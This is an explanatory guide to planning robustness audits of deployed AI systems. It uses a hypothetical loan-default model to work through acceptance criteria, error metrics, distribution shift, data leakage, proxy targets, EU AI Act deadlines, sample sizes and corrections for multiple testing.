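# Designing a robustness audit for a deployed AI system

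## What a robustness audit is

In a robustness audit, an auditor examines an AI system that is already in use and judges whether it still behaves acceptably when its circumstances change. For example, people with unfamiliar histories may start applying for loans, or someone may write an input to fool the system. The auditor also checks whether the system works well on average but badly for one group, whether its probabilities match what later happens, and whether the performance its developers reported was real. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) could find no settled list of requirements for robustness audits, so they drew one up in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*.

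### The system, the claim and the evidence

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a system as deployed once it is at least partially in operation. A deployed system nearly always includes more than a model. For example, a hypothetical lender might use a tree-based model, which combines many small decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the application, to predict the probability that the borrower will default within twelve months. A data pipeline collects income, debts and repayment history and converts them into the form the model expects. Every application with a predicted probability of default at or above a threshold of 0.20 goes to human reviewers, who make the decision.

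Each of these parts can fail while the others are sound. If a data supplier switches from yearly to monthly income, the pipeline will feed the model incomes twelve times too small, and a good model will flag the wrong people. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue more generally in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that a model's benchmark score gives only a narrow view of the pipeline, infrastructure and people around it. Rao and colleagues stress that tests before release are also limited because developers mostly run them in controlled settings, and real users and data do not stay within those settings.

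An auditor might add random errors to the reported incomes, run the applications through the model again and count how many defaulters it still flags. The work of the audit is to decide whether that count is good enough, whether the errors resembled the mistakes in real applications, and whether a result for the model alone carries over to the whole system. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, tests supply evidence about behaviour, and the auditor judges whether that evidence supports a robustness claim.

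A robustness claim is a statement that a named system keeps a stated level of behaviour under stated conditions. For example, "The model will flag at least 40% of defaulters as long as the default rate stays below 15%" can be tested, whereas "The lender's model is robust" is too vague to audit. The 40% is the acceptance criterion, the result that decides whether the claim holds, and the auditor has to set it before testing. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that analysts with the same data can reach opposite verdicts when nobody has specified the criterion. They use the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for American courts. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool had unequal false-positive rates by race, to the disadvantage of Black defendants, and the developer answered that it satisfied a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups.

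One failure is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but a system that passes a set of targeted tests may still fail somewhere the auditor did not look. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) build a statistical method on this asymmetry in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. They define a failure mode as a sufficiently large subgroup of cases on which average performance falls below a target. They prove that passing an audit can certify a system as robust if the auditor's search strategy would eventually find a failure mode whenever one exists. This condition is demanding, and without it a favourable conclusion applies only to the conditions the auditor tested.

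In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" may be a better word than "audit" when a product team examines its own system, since a conflict of interest can compromise the findings. This concern is weaker for an internal unit with real independence and power.

### Counting the errors of the loan model

In the audited month the lender made 10,000 loans, and 1,000 of the borrowers defaulted within the year. The model had flagged 2,000 of the loans, and 440 of those defaulted.

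| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged (score 0.20 or higher) | 440 | 1,560 | 2,000 |
| Passed (score below 0.20) | 560 | 7,440 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

So the model caught 440 defaulters, missed 560, wrongly flagged 1,560 good borrowers and correctly passed 7,440. The table gives four basic measures. The true-positive rate, the share of defaulters that the model flags, is 440 / 1,000, or 44%. The false-positive rate, the share of good borrowers that it wrongly flags, is 1,560 / 9,000, or 17.3%. Precision, the share of flagged loans that end in default, is 440 / 2,000, or 22%. The error rate, the share of all loans that the model misclassifies, is (560 + 1,560) / 10,000, or 21.2%.

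The error rate is the easiest of these measures to misread. A lender that flagged nobody would have an error rate of only 10%, or 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 loans, but would catch no defaulters. The model's precision of 22% is a little more than twice what chance would give, since 2,000 loans picked at random would contain about 200 defaulters. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a missed default costs compared with an unnecessary review, which the formulas in the table don't measure.

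All four measures depend on the threshold, but a fifth, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not. It is the probability that a random defaulter scores above a random borrower who repays, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The calculation pairs every defaulter with every borrower who repays, here 1,000 × 9,000 = 9 million pairs, and finds the share in which the defaulter has the higher score, counting ties as half.

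The four counts determine the order of only some of these pairs. Each of the 440 flagged defaulters scored above each of the 7,440 good borrowers whom the model passed, so about 3.27 million pairs (36%) are in the right order. Each of the 560 missed defaulters scored below each of the 1,560 wrongly flagged borrowers, so about 0.87 million (10%) are in the wrong order. In the remaining pairs, both borrowers are on the same side of the threshold, so the AUROC could be anything from 0.36 to 0.90, and the auditor needs the individual scores to calculate it. The AUROC also misses changes that leave the order of the scores intact. If a software fault halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but many risky loans would drop below 0.20 and go unreviewed.

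The table could be compiled only because the reviewers approve nearly all the loan applications that reach them. If they had refused the 2,000 flagged applications, nobody would know which of those borrowers would have repaid. This problem is called selective labels. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) describes it as one of two common reasons why a model's measured performance misleads. The other is a change in the applicants.

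### How the data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in deployment.

- Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the link between inputs and outcomes holds: the lender advertises to students, more applicants have short credit histories, and an applicant with any given history is exactly as risky as before.
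- Under label shift, the share of each outcome changes while the people within each outcome look the same: defaults become twice as common, but defaulters have the same incomes and debts that defaulters always had.
- Concept drift is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs: interest rates rise, and an income that used to cover a given debt no longer does.

Label shift can raise a model's precision and its error rate at the same time. Suppose the loan model's default rate doubles from 10% to 20%. Defaulters and good borrowers each look the same as before, so the model still flags 44% of defaulters and 17.3% of good borrowers. In 10,000 loans, that is 880 defaulters and about 1,387 good borrowers. Precision rises from 22% to 39%, although the model has not changed, and the error rate rises from 21.2% to 25.1%.

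The predicted probabilities also become wrong. The overall odds of default have risen from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and under pure label shift the odds for every application rise by the same factor. An application that used to carry a 20% risk (odds of 1:4) now carries a 36% risk. Label shift and concept drift are therefore less distinct than their definitions suggest, since both change the risk of the same application. Label shift differs in that the same correction to the odds fixes every prediction.

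### Five checks and two kinds of leakage

The audit consists of five checks. The check for data leakage can show that the lender's performance figures were inflated from the start, or that the model reveals facts about past borrowers. The check for distribution shift can show that current applications no longer resemble the ones the developers used, and how much harm that does. The check for manipulation involves submitting adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered or written to make the system fail. For instance, an applicant might get under the threshold by splitting one large debt into several small ones, without being any safer. The calibration check tests whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If they match poorly, borrowers with scores near 0.20 may default 36% of the time, and the threshold no longer separates the risks the lender intended. The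 fairness check repeats the four counts for each group of borrowers. It may find, for example, that reliable borrowers in one group go to manual review twice as often as reliable borrowers in the others.

Two research communities use "data leakage" to mean different things. One is evaluation leakage, which is information that reaches the model or its developers and makes test results better than results in real use. For example, the lender's training table might include the number of payment reminders each borrower received. The lender sends reminders after missed payments, so the column almost reveals the correct answer in testing, but it is empty when a borrower applies. With language models, leakage usually comes from test material in the training text. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), a study of 83 software-engineering benchmarks, counts both exact copies and items with the same meaning in other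 words as leakage.

In training-data exposure, information flows in the opposite direction, from the training records out through the model's outputs. *Survey: Leakage and Privacy at Inference Time* (2021) uses "leakage" in this sense and covers both accidental disclosure and deliberate attacks. For example, someone who can query the loan model might work out from its scores that a neighbour once borrowed from this lender. A deployed system can have either kind of leakage without the other, so the auditor tests for both, and a finding of "no data leakage" is of little use unless it specifies which kind.

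### Why the checks belong together

The evidence suggests that a good result on one measure of reliability can't stand in for results on the others. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) measured more than 500 models on accuracy, robustness to shift, adversarial robustness, calibration and the ability to recognise inputs outside the model's domain. The five scores were largely independent of one another, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to particular datasets. Fairness and leakage were not among the five, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to correlate more strongly with the other measures.

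A single change in the world can damage several properties of a system at once, and some metrics will not detect it. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on loans that the American platform LendingClub issued in 2013 and applied them to loans from 2016. The default rate in the data had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, hardly changed, with a range of 0.61 to 0.65 on the 2013 loans and 0.62 to 0.66 on the 2016 loans. But the expected calibration error on the 2016 loans was 0.07 to 0.08, which means that predicted default probabilities differed from observed default rates by an average of seven or eight percentage points across bands of scores, weighted by the size of each band.

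A uniform correction to the odds removed between 64% and 93% of that error, as expected under label shift. But Shoeibi and colleagues could not establish why the default rate rose. The public dataset omits loans whose outcome was still unsettled, so the rise may partly reflect which loans were included. They also did not compare groups of borrowers.

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), Parikh, Petersen and colleagues compared groups in simulations. They trained models on data in which two groups had equal outcome rates, then made the rates diverge in the test population without changing the models. One set of models had learned to treat people with the same outcome alike, whatever their group. For these models, the gap in error rates between groups stayed small (0.05 before the change, 0.03 after), but the gap in the share of people with a positive prediction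 grew from 0.01 to 0.32, and calibration also diverged between the groups. An auditor who tracked only error rates would have missed both changes. The evidence from lending is weaker. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), one measure of the gap between racial groups ranged from about 0.01 to 0.08 across test years with the same model architecture, but the recession behind the largest swings was simulated.

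Evaluation leakage corrupts the baseline for every other comparison. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reports of leakage from 17 research fields, affecting 329 papers. They then reworked studies that predicted civil wars, a field where complex models had seemed far superior to logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every paper that claimed this superiority failed to reproduce because of leakage, and without the leakage the complex models did not do substantively better.

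Not all leakage is this destructive. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports that, across 2,047 datasets, leakage inflated AUROC by anywhere from under 0.005 to over 0.07, depending on the type. The best credit model in the LendingClub study had an AUROC only 0.16 above chance, so an inflation of 0.07 would be a large part of such a model's apparent skill.

Evaluation leakage would mislead an auditor of the invented lender. Suppose its developers had measured the true-positive rate before release on a table containing the payment reminders, and had reported a figure well above 44%. The drop to 44% in live use would look like distribution shift. The lender might then retrain the model on newer data, with the same column still in the table, and get the same false figure again. The auditor therefore has to determine whether evaluation leakage occurred before attributing any fall in performance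 to a change in the world.

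## Setting the scope, the claims and the sample size

An auditor who starts with whatever is easiest to test will usually test only the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of 58 publications on auditing whole AI systems, cites a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. Planning corrects for this habit and sets the standard of success before anyone has seen a result.

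### Drawing the boundary

The system boundary is the list of parts whose failure counts as a failure of the system. For the invented lender, it should include the credit bureau's data feed, the pipeline, the model, the 0.20 threshold, the software that passes flagged applications to reviewers, and the reviewers. If that software dropped some applications on busy days, the model's true-positive rate would still be 44%, but some of the 440 flagged defaulters would get loans without review. The auditor also records what lies outside the boundary and why. Debt collection, for instance, is outside because it starts only after the lending decision.

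The audit's scope should include outside suppliers even when the auditor can't inspect them. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude models without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. The loan system could fail in a less noticeable way if the credit bureau changed its definition of a missed payment. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that the auditor list each external dependency, assess how the system would be affected if that dependency failed or changed, and state how limited access to it weakens the conclusion. Even if the bureau refuses to open its records, the auditor can blank out or alter the bureau's fields in old applications and see how the scores change.

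Aerospace requires audits of how parts work together, and evidence about a fault has to come from the level of the system where the fault occurs. By the same reasoning, a claim about the whole loan system needs a test of the whole system. The auditor can submit made-up applications and check which ones reach a reviewer.

### Checking the prediction target

A model's target is the recorded outcome it learned to predict. The target is often a proxy for something nobody recorded, and if the proxy is poor, the model can predict it well and still do harm.

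The best-known case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so it predicted lower costs for them. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

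An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would probably have found nothing wrong. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisits the case and reports that the model predicted costs equally well for both groups. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) say the model was "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want every audit to record who chose the target, which alternatives they considered, and why the target represents the real goal.

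The auditor can also test a target by comparing it with a more direct measure on a sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating* did this for the health case with 1,024 patients (3% of the available data). It compared total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions as possible targets.

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found the same problem in a Latin American child-welfare system that scored 3.9 million children. Officials presented the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated. The model actually predicted whether the child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. Its developers had tried five targets and kept the one the model predicted best. Many children suffer serious abuse without ever entering such a programme, in some cases because the agency never hears of them. Their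 records count as negative cases, so the model learns to treat children like them as safe.

This was one of four patterns that Galdon Clavell and Magaard report from their evaluations in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Another was performance figures that look less impressive once the auditor considers how rare the outcome is. The child-welfare model had an AUROC of 0.94, but at the threshold in use it caught only 73% of the children who were later separated from their families. About 3 children in 1,000 were separated, and the system raised alerts for the top 5%. Among 100,000 children, that implies 5,000 alerts, of which about 219 would be correct, a precision of roughly 4%. Strictly, the rarity of the outcome doesn't inflate the AUROC, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard say it does, because the AUROC compares pairs of children, one separated and one not, and doesn't depend on how many there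 are of each. But they are right that it doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold.

The other two patterns concern who is in the data. The system scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the developers had excluded them from training and testing. Disparities also persisted after developers removed protected attributes. The model had no variable for indigenous status, but it still predicted higher risk for indigenous children than for other children. The commissioning institutions never released the report on this system, so the only public account of it comes from the organisation that carried out the audit.

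The audit should also question the lender's target, default within twelve months. This target ignores defaults in the second year and treats a default on $200 the same as a default on $20,000. It also counts a borrower who repays by falling behind on rent as a success, which conflicts with the lender's stated aim if that aim is to protect people from unaffordable debt.

### Turning a concern into a claim

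"The model might stop catching defaulters" is a concern. The matching claim, that the model will flag at least 40% of them while the default rate stays below 15%, still leaves some details open. Written out in full, it could read:

> The loan system sends at least 40% of borrowers who default within twelve months to manual review. The system consists of the current model, its data pipeline, the 0.20 threshold and the review queue. The claim covers all loans granted in a calendar month in which the default rate is below 15% and no supplier has changed its data format. It holds if the whole 95% confidence interval for the true-positive rate is at or above 40%, and fails if the whole interval is below 40%. Any other result is undecided. The claim does not cover refused applicants or deliberate manipulation.

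The verdict "undecided" keeps people from treating an inconclusive result from a small sample as good news. The 40% criterion should be based on the consequences of error. Suppose a review costs $60, and each defaulter who goes to review saves the lender $300 on average because the reviewer reduces the loan. Then 2,000 reviews cost $120,000, which the lender recovers if they include 400 of the 1,000 defaulters, or 40%. This calculation leaves out the burden on the 1,560 good borrowers who wait for a needless review, so the lender's finance department shouldn't set the criterion alone.

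Other concerns need their own claims. For example, the worry that a supplier might switch from reporting yearly income to reporting monthly income could become the claim that the pipeline rejects at least 99% of batches in which every income is one-twelfth of the correct figure.

The October 2026 study by Owotogbe and colleagues provides the most complete checklist of what a plan should contain. They reviewed 74 papers, derived 43 requirements for robustness audits, and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and the practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on outside suppliers. The ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because only 8% of the people invited responded and it is easy to agree that audits should have a clear scope or an independent auditor. Nobody has yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits.

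### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act doesn't supply the auditor's acceptance criteria. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives no numbers for the "appropriate" level that high-risk systems must maintain throughout their lives. It does have several specific requirements:

- The instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it, which gives an auditor a baseline to compare with live results.
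- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems.
- If the system keeps learning in use, its developers must limit feedback loops.
- The system must resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against corrupted training data or pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

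A feedback loop arises when a model's outputs influence the data it later receives. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists feedback loops among the causes of distribution shift. The Act's requirement on feedback loops does not strictly apply to the loan model, because the model doesn't learn in use. But the lender can create the same problem each time it retrains the model on loans that its reviewers have altered.

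The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring for loans, which falls under Annex III of the Act, as an example of a high-risk use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which already have their own safety laws. Systems in use before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The invented lender could therefore run its present model past December 2027 without meeting Article 15.

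Technical standards might eventually make "appropriate" measurable. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, one standard had been published, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Under the amending regulation, deployers such as the lender also get a limited right to process sensitive data like ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. Without such data, an auditor often can't compare groups.

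### Access and independence

The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on what the lender lets them see. Black-box access lets them submit inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets them inspect the model's internal workings. Documentary access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls "outside-the-box", covers training data, code, internal test results and deployment details.

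| Access | What the loan auditor can do | A conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit altered applications and read the scores | Splitting one debt into three took this applicant below 0.20 |
| White-box | Read every split in the decision trees | No change to reported debt alone would take this applicant below 0.20 |
| Documentary | Trace each column of the training table and read the logs | The column of payment reminders did not exist when borrowers applied |

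*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. That seems right, since documents can be out of date or wrong. The paper's further claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong, because the lender might, even by accident, give the auditor a test copy with an older pipeline. A simple safeguard is to resubmit a few hundred past applications and compare the scores with those in the live logs.

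*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* argues for more than black-box access, because white-box access permits stronger attacks and documents help the auditor choose better tests. The health-cost case supports this. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the disparity because they had the algorithm's inputs, its target and the patients' later health. They note that researchers without such information can only guess at the mechanism.

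Auditors with good access can be less independent, since the people with the fullest access usually work for the organisation under audit. Owotogbe and colleagues ask for independent review with controls on conflicts of interest, open methods and enough access for the claim in question. At the lender, an internal unit could meet this standard if the model's developers did not choose the tests, see the test data or edit the findings.

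An outside auditor may be less independent than it appears, because whoever pays for the audit often decides whether the report is published. Galdon Clavell and Magaard contrast the unpublished child-welfare audit with their audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. The funder of the Robot Laura audit published it in full, but they judged the suppressed child-welfare findings more alarming. They recommend guaranteeing publication in the contract, before the audit has produced any findings.

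### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A loan granted in December 2026 has no final outcome until December 2027. Any measured true-positive rate therefore describes the system as it was at least a year ago, so the auditor needs separate checks on current applications.

Measuring outcomes too early can make the model's precision look worse than it is. Suppose that half of the eventual defaults happen in the first six months, and that flagged and missed defaults occur at the same pace. After six months, the audited month would show 500 defaults, 220 of them among the flagged loans. The true-positive rate would still be 44%, but precision would be 11% instead of 22%, so the model would seem to have deteriorated. The auditor can avoid this mistake by comparing groups of loans at the same age, or by using an early signal, such as a payment 60 days late, with its own acceptance criterion. Before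 using such a signal, the auditor would check on older loans how often it led to default.

Some outcomes never occur because the system's own decision prevented them. This happens when the lender refuses an application, which is the source of selective labels. It also happens, less obviously, when the lender grants the loan but a reviewer changes its terms. Suppose reviewers reduced some of the flagged loans and prevented 60 defaults. Those 60 borrowers appear in the table of results as false alarms, although the model was right about them. Without the reviewers' changes, the model would have flagged 500 of 1,060 defaulters, or 47%, and its precision would have been 25%.

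In the Robot Laura audit, the system predicted that 31.2% of the men in the sample would die in hospital, and 17.4% died. Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute the gap to deliberate over-prediction, which reduces the number of missed patients. But alerts are supposed to prompt treatment, so some patients may have survived because of the prediction, and we can't tell how many from these figures.

The cleanest remedy is to let a small random sample of flagged applications go through without intervention and record the outcomes. A lender can afford that, but a hospital can't ethically withhold care from patients it believes to be in danger. When withholding intervention would be unethical, the auditor should restrict the claim to outcomes under current human intervention practices.

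### How many loans the audit needs

The auditor has every loan from the audited month, but the claim is about how the system behaves in general, so the month is a sample and its results include some luck. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Rearranged, the number of cases needed for a margin *m* is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

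For a true-positive rate near 44% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.44 × 0.56 / 0.0025, or about 379 defaulters. Borrowers who repay don't count toward this number because the true-positive rate is calculated only from defaulters. An audit that reports results by group needs 379 defaulters in each group.

Suppose the borrowers fall into two groups, A and B. Group B receives 20% of the loans and defaults at a rate of 14%, so only 2.8% of all loans are group B defaults. To find 379 of them, the auditor needs about 13,500 loans, or roughly six weeks of lending. The audited month falls short:

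| | Loans | Defaulters | Margin around 44% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| Group A | 8,000 | 720 | ±3.6 points |
| Group B | 2,000 | 280 | ±5.8 points |

For all borrowers together, the interval runs from 40.9% to 47.1%, so the claim of at least 40% narrowly holds. If the model also flagged 44% of group B's defaulters, that group's interval would run from 38.2% to 49.8%, and the same claim would be undecided.

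Comparing groups takes even more data. With 379 defaulters in each group, the margin on the difference between the two rates is about 7 points, so a gap of 6 points could easily be chance. Halving a margin takes four times as many cases. Where outcomes cost money to collect, the auditor can save by sampling group B directly, which takes about 2,700 of its loans. All these figures assume that borrowers default independently. If a factory closes and many of its workers default together, the true margins are wider.

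### Many tests, and their order

Eight measures in each of five groups make forty checks. At the 5% level, each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which means flagging a problem that doesn't exist. If the checks are independent and the system has no real problems, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Checks on the same loans usually overlap, which changes the exact figure, but an auditor who runs forty checks should still expect a "significant" result in a sound system.

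The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of checks. With 40 checks, each one raises an alarm only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real problem) is at most 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and sometimes detects more problems. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

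The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported problems to 5%. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.00125, and reports that one and all those before it. Suppose the four smallest are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0030 and 0.0048, and the rest are above 0.05. The auditor would report two problems using Bonferroni or Holm, and four using Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search for weak spots that the auditor will examine again on fresh data, while the stricter methods suit findings that could lead the lender to withdraw the model.

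Every correction for multiple testing makes real problems easier to miss. With a Bonferroni correction, keeping the margin at 5 points would take about 1,030 defaulters per group instead of 379. Auditors usually do better to name a few decisive claims in advance and treat everything else as exploration. They can also put the decisive checks in a fixed order, test each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first that finds no problem. This needs no correction, but the later checks may never be formally tested. Repeating the same check every month also raises the false-alarm rate and needs its own methods.

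The auditor checks for evaluation leakage first, because it can invalidate the baseline for everything else. The auditor next checks the data and outcome labels, then measures overall performance, the effect of changed data, calibration and differences between groups. Tests for manipulation and training-data exposure can run at any point on a copy of the system. Most don't depend on whether recent borrowers repaid, so the auditor can start them while the last loans are still maturing.

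## Checking whether the reported performance is inflated by leakage

Developers usually test a model by setting aside some of their records as a test set, fitting the model to the rest (the training set), and measuring how well it predicts the outcomes in the test set. The result is a fair guide to real use only if the model gets no information in the test that it would lack in practice.

The audit checks for leakage first because leakage makes the baseline for the other checks unreliable. An inflated figure can also lead the lender to set acceptance criteria that no model could meet without leakage. The check takes little effort because it needs only the training table, the code and the logs, not new outcomes.

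The developers' written report is not enough to check for leakage. In the civil war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan reworked, nobody could have found any of the errors by reading the papers. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and by May 2024 their running list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The list doesn't measure how common leakage is, because it includes only reviews that found errors. But in some of those reviews, nearly all the papers had errors. In law, for example, Medvedeva and colleagues found them in 156 of 171 papers.

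### How the answers get into the test

The most damaging leak is a feature that contains the outcome, like the lender's count of payment reminders. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case from medicine, in which every model reached at least 98.75% accuracy once its inputs included measurements that form part of the definition of the disease, regardless of how it had performed without them. The models were reconstructing the diagnostic rule. Inputs that only correlate with the diagnostic criteria added at most five percentage points.

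Free text is harder to check for leakage than columns of numbers. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out that doctors' notes often mention a decision before anyone formally carries it out. A filter that removes every note written after the prediction leaves these hints in place.

Duplicates and related records split between the training and test sets let a model recognise a test case instead of predicting it. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, examined a system that reads rescue gestures from drone video with a reported accuracy above 99%. Its developers had filmed six people and put a random 10% of the frames in the test set. With only six people, a 90/10 split had to put frames of the same person in both sets. Varga could show from the published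 results that the test was invalid, but not how well the system would perform on people it wasn't trained on. A lender has the same problem if a borrower's first loan is in the training set and their second is in the test set.

Developers also leak information when they prepare the data before splitting it. They might rescale a column using the average of all records, or fill gaps with the overall median. Some preparation uses the outcomes, such as target encoding, which replaces a category like the borrower's employer with the default rate among its members. If an employer has only two borrowers in the table and one of them is in the test set, that borrower's outcome makes up half of the rate the model receives.

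A random split also lets the model train on loans made after the ones it is tested on. If loans from the middle of a recession are in the training set and loans from its first month are in the test set, the model has learned about the downturn from data that no lender would have had when making the test loans.

Finally, developers can leak information from the test set by using it to choose between models. If they try twenty versions of a model and keep the one with the best test score, part of its lead is luck. The same happens when they vary only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), test scores that rise from version to version with no matching gain on independent data are a warning sign.

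### Which forms matter most

Two studies have measured these effects by running a clean and a leaky procedure on the same data and comparing the AUROCs. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, on datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, tested five kinds of leakage on six public and two synthetic datasets, with three kinds of model and five random splits, for a total of 600 comparisons.

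| What the developers did | Added AUROC, 2,047 datasets | Added AUROC, 8 datasets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rescaled columns using all records | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filled gaps using all records | – | −0.001 |
| Chose features using all outcomes | 0.001 to 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Target-encoded using all outcomes | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Left copies of test records in training | 0.013 to 0.026 | 0.015 |
| Ignored dates when splitting | 0.023 | – |
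| Kept the best of ten configurations | 0.040 | – |
| Kept the best of ten seeds | 0.016 to 0.045 | – |

Some rows cover only part of the larger collection. The figure for dates comes from 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, and the figure for duplicates assumes that 10% of the records are duplicates and that the model memorises well.

The studies agree that rescaling, the mistake textbooks warn about most, does almost no harm on ordinary tables. They also agree that the amount of inflation depends on the type of model. In Sharma's benchmark, duplicates inflated the score by 0.026 for random forests, which are tree-based, but by only 0.007 for logistic regression. The lender's model is also tree-based, so its auditor should take duplicates seriously. Target encoding inflated the score most when categories were rare, by 0.059 with about two records per category compared with 0.006 with fifty.

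Selecting features on all the data inflates performance mainly when a dataset has many columns and few rows. Some useless columns will then match the outcomes by chance, and the developer will pick them. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* reports an effect of 0.001 on typical datasets, while Sharma found 0.019 after adding at least 150 columns of random noise to every dataset. The added noise left seven of Sharma's eight datasets with more than one column for every ten rows. In that range, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* reports a similar average effect of 0.018. A lender with thirty columns and 10,000 loans should see little inflation from this kind of leakage.

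The figures for choosing by test score need more careful interpretation. The two values for seeds come from separate experiments in the same study, and the lower one is for random forests. The gains from choosing seeds and configurations also depend on the amount of data. With 10,000 rows, choosing the best of ten seeds added only 0.005. Choosing the best of ten configurations still added 0.039, but according to the study, about 90% of that came from real differences between algorithms, which developers are right to exploit. For a dataset as large as the lender's, leakage from choosing by test score probably adds less than 0.01.

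The effect of dates is the least certain. Only 57% of the 14 datasets showed any inflation, and the estimate for credit-card fraud was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 records but 0.013 on the full dataset. An auditor also can't add up the rows of the table, because when the study combined four leaks, the total effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 92% of datasets.

Neither study measured the effect of features that contain the outcome, which can make a mediocre model look nearly perfect. The table therefore omits them, and an auditor who followed its ranking would start in the wrong place. I would look for these features first, then check for duplicates and target encoding, and leave rescaling until last.

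### Testing the loan model

The developers of the hypothetical loan model reported an AUROC of 0.82 from a random split of past loans. The model makes its prediction when someone applies, so the auditor checks which system writes each column of the training table, and when. A field's creation date doesn't show when its current value was entered, because systems overwrite fields. The "employer" field might have been created at application but hold what the borrower told a debt collector a year later. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore calls for data as they stood at the time of the decision, with later revisions taken into account.

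The auditor takes several hundred old loans and uses the lender's logs to compare the values in the training table with those the live pipeline received on the day of each application. The reminder count is empty in every log but positive for most defaulters in the training table. All the other columns match.

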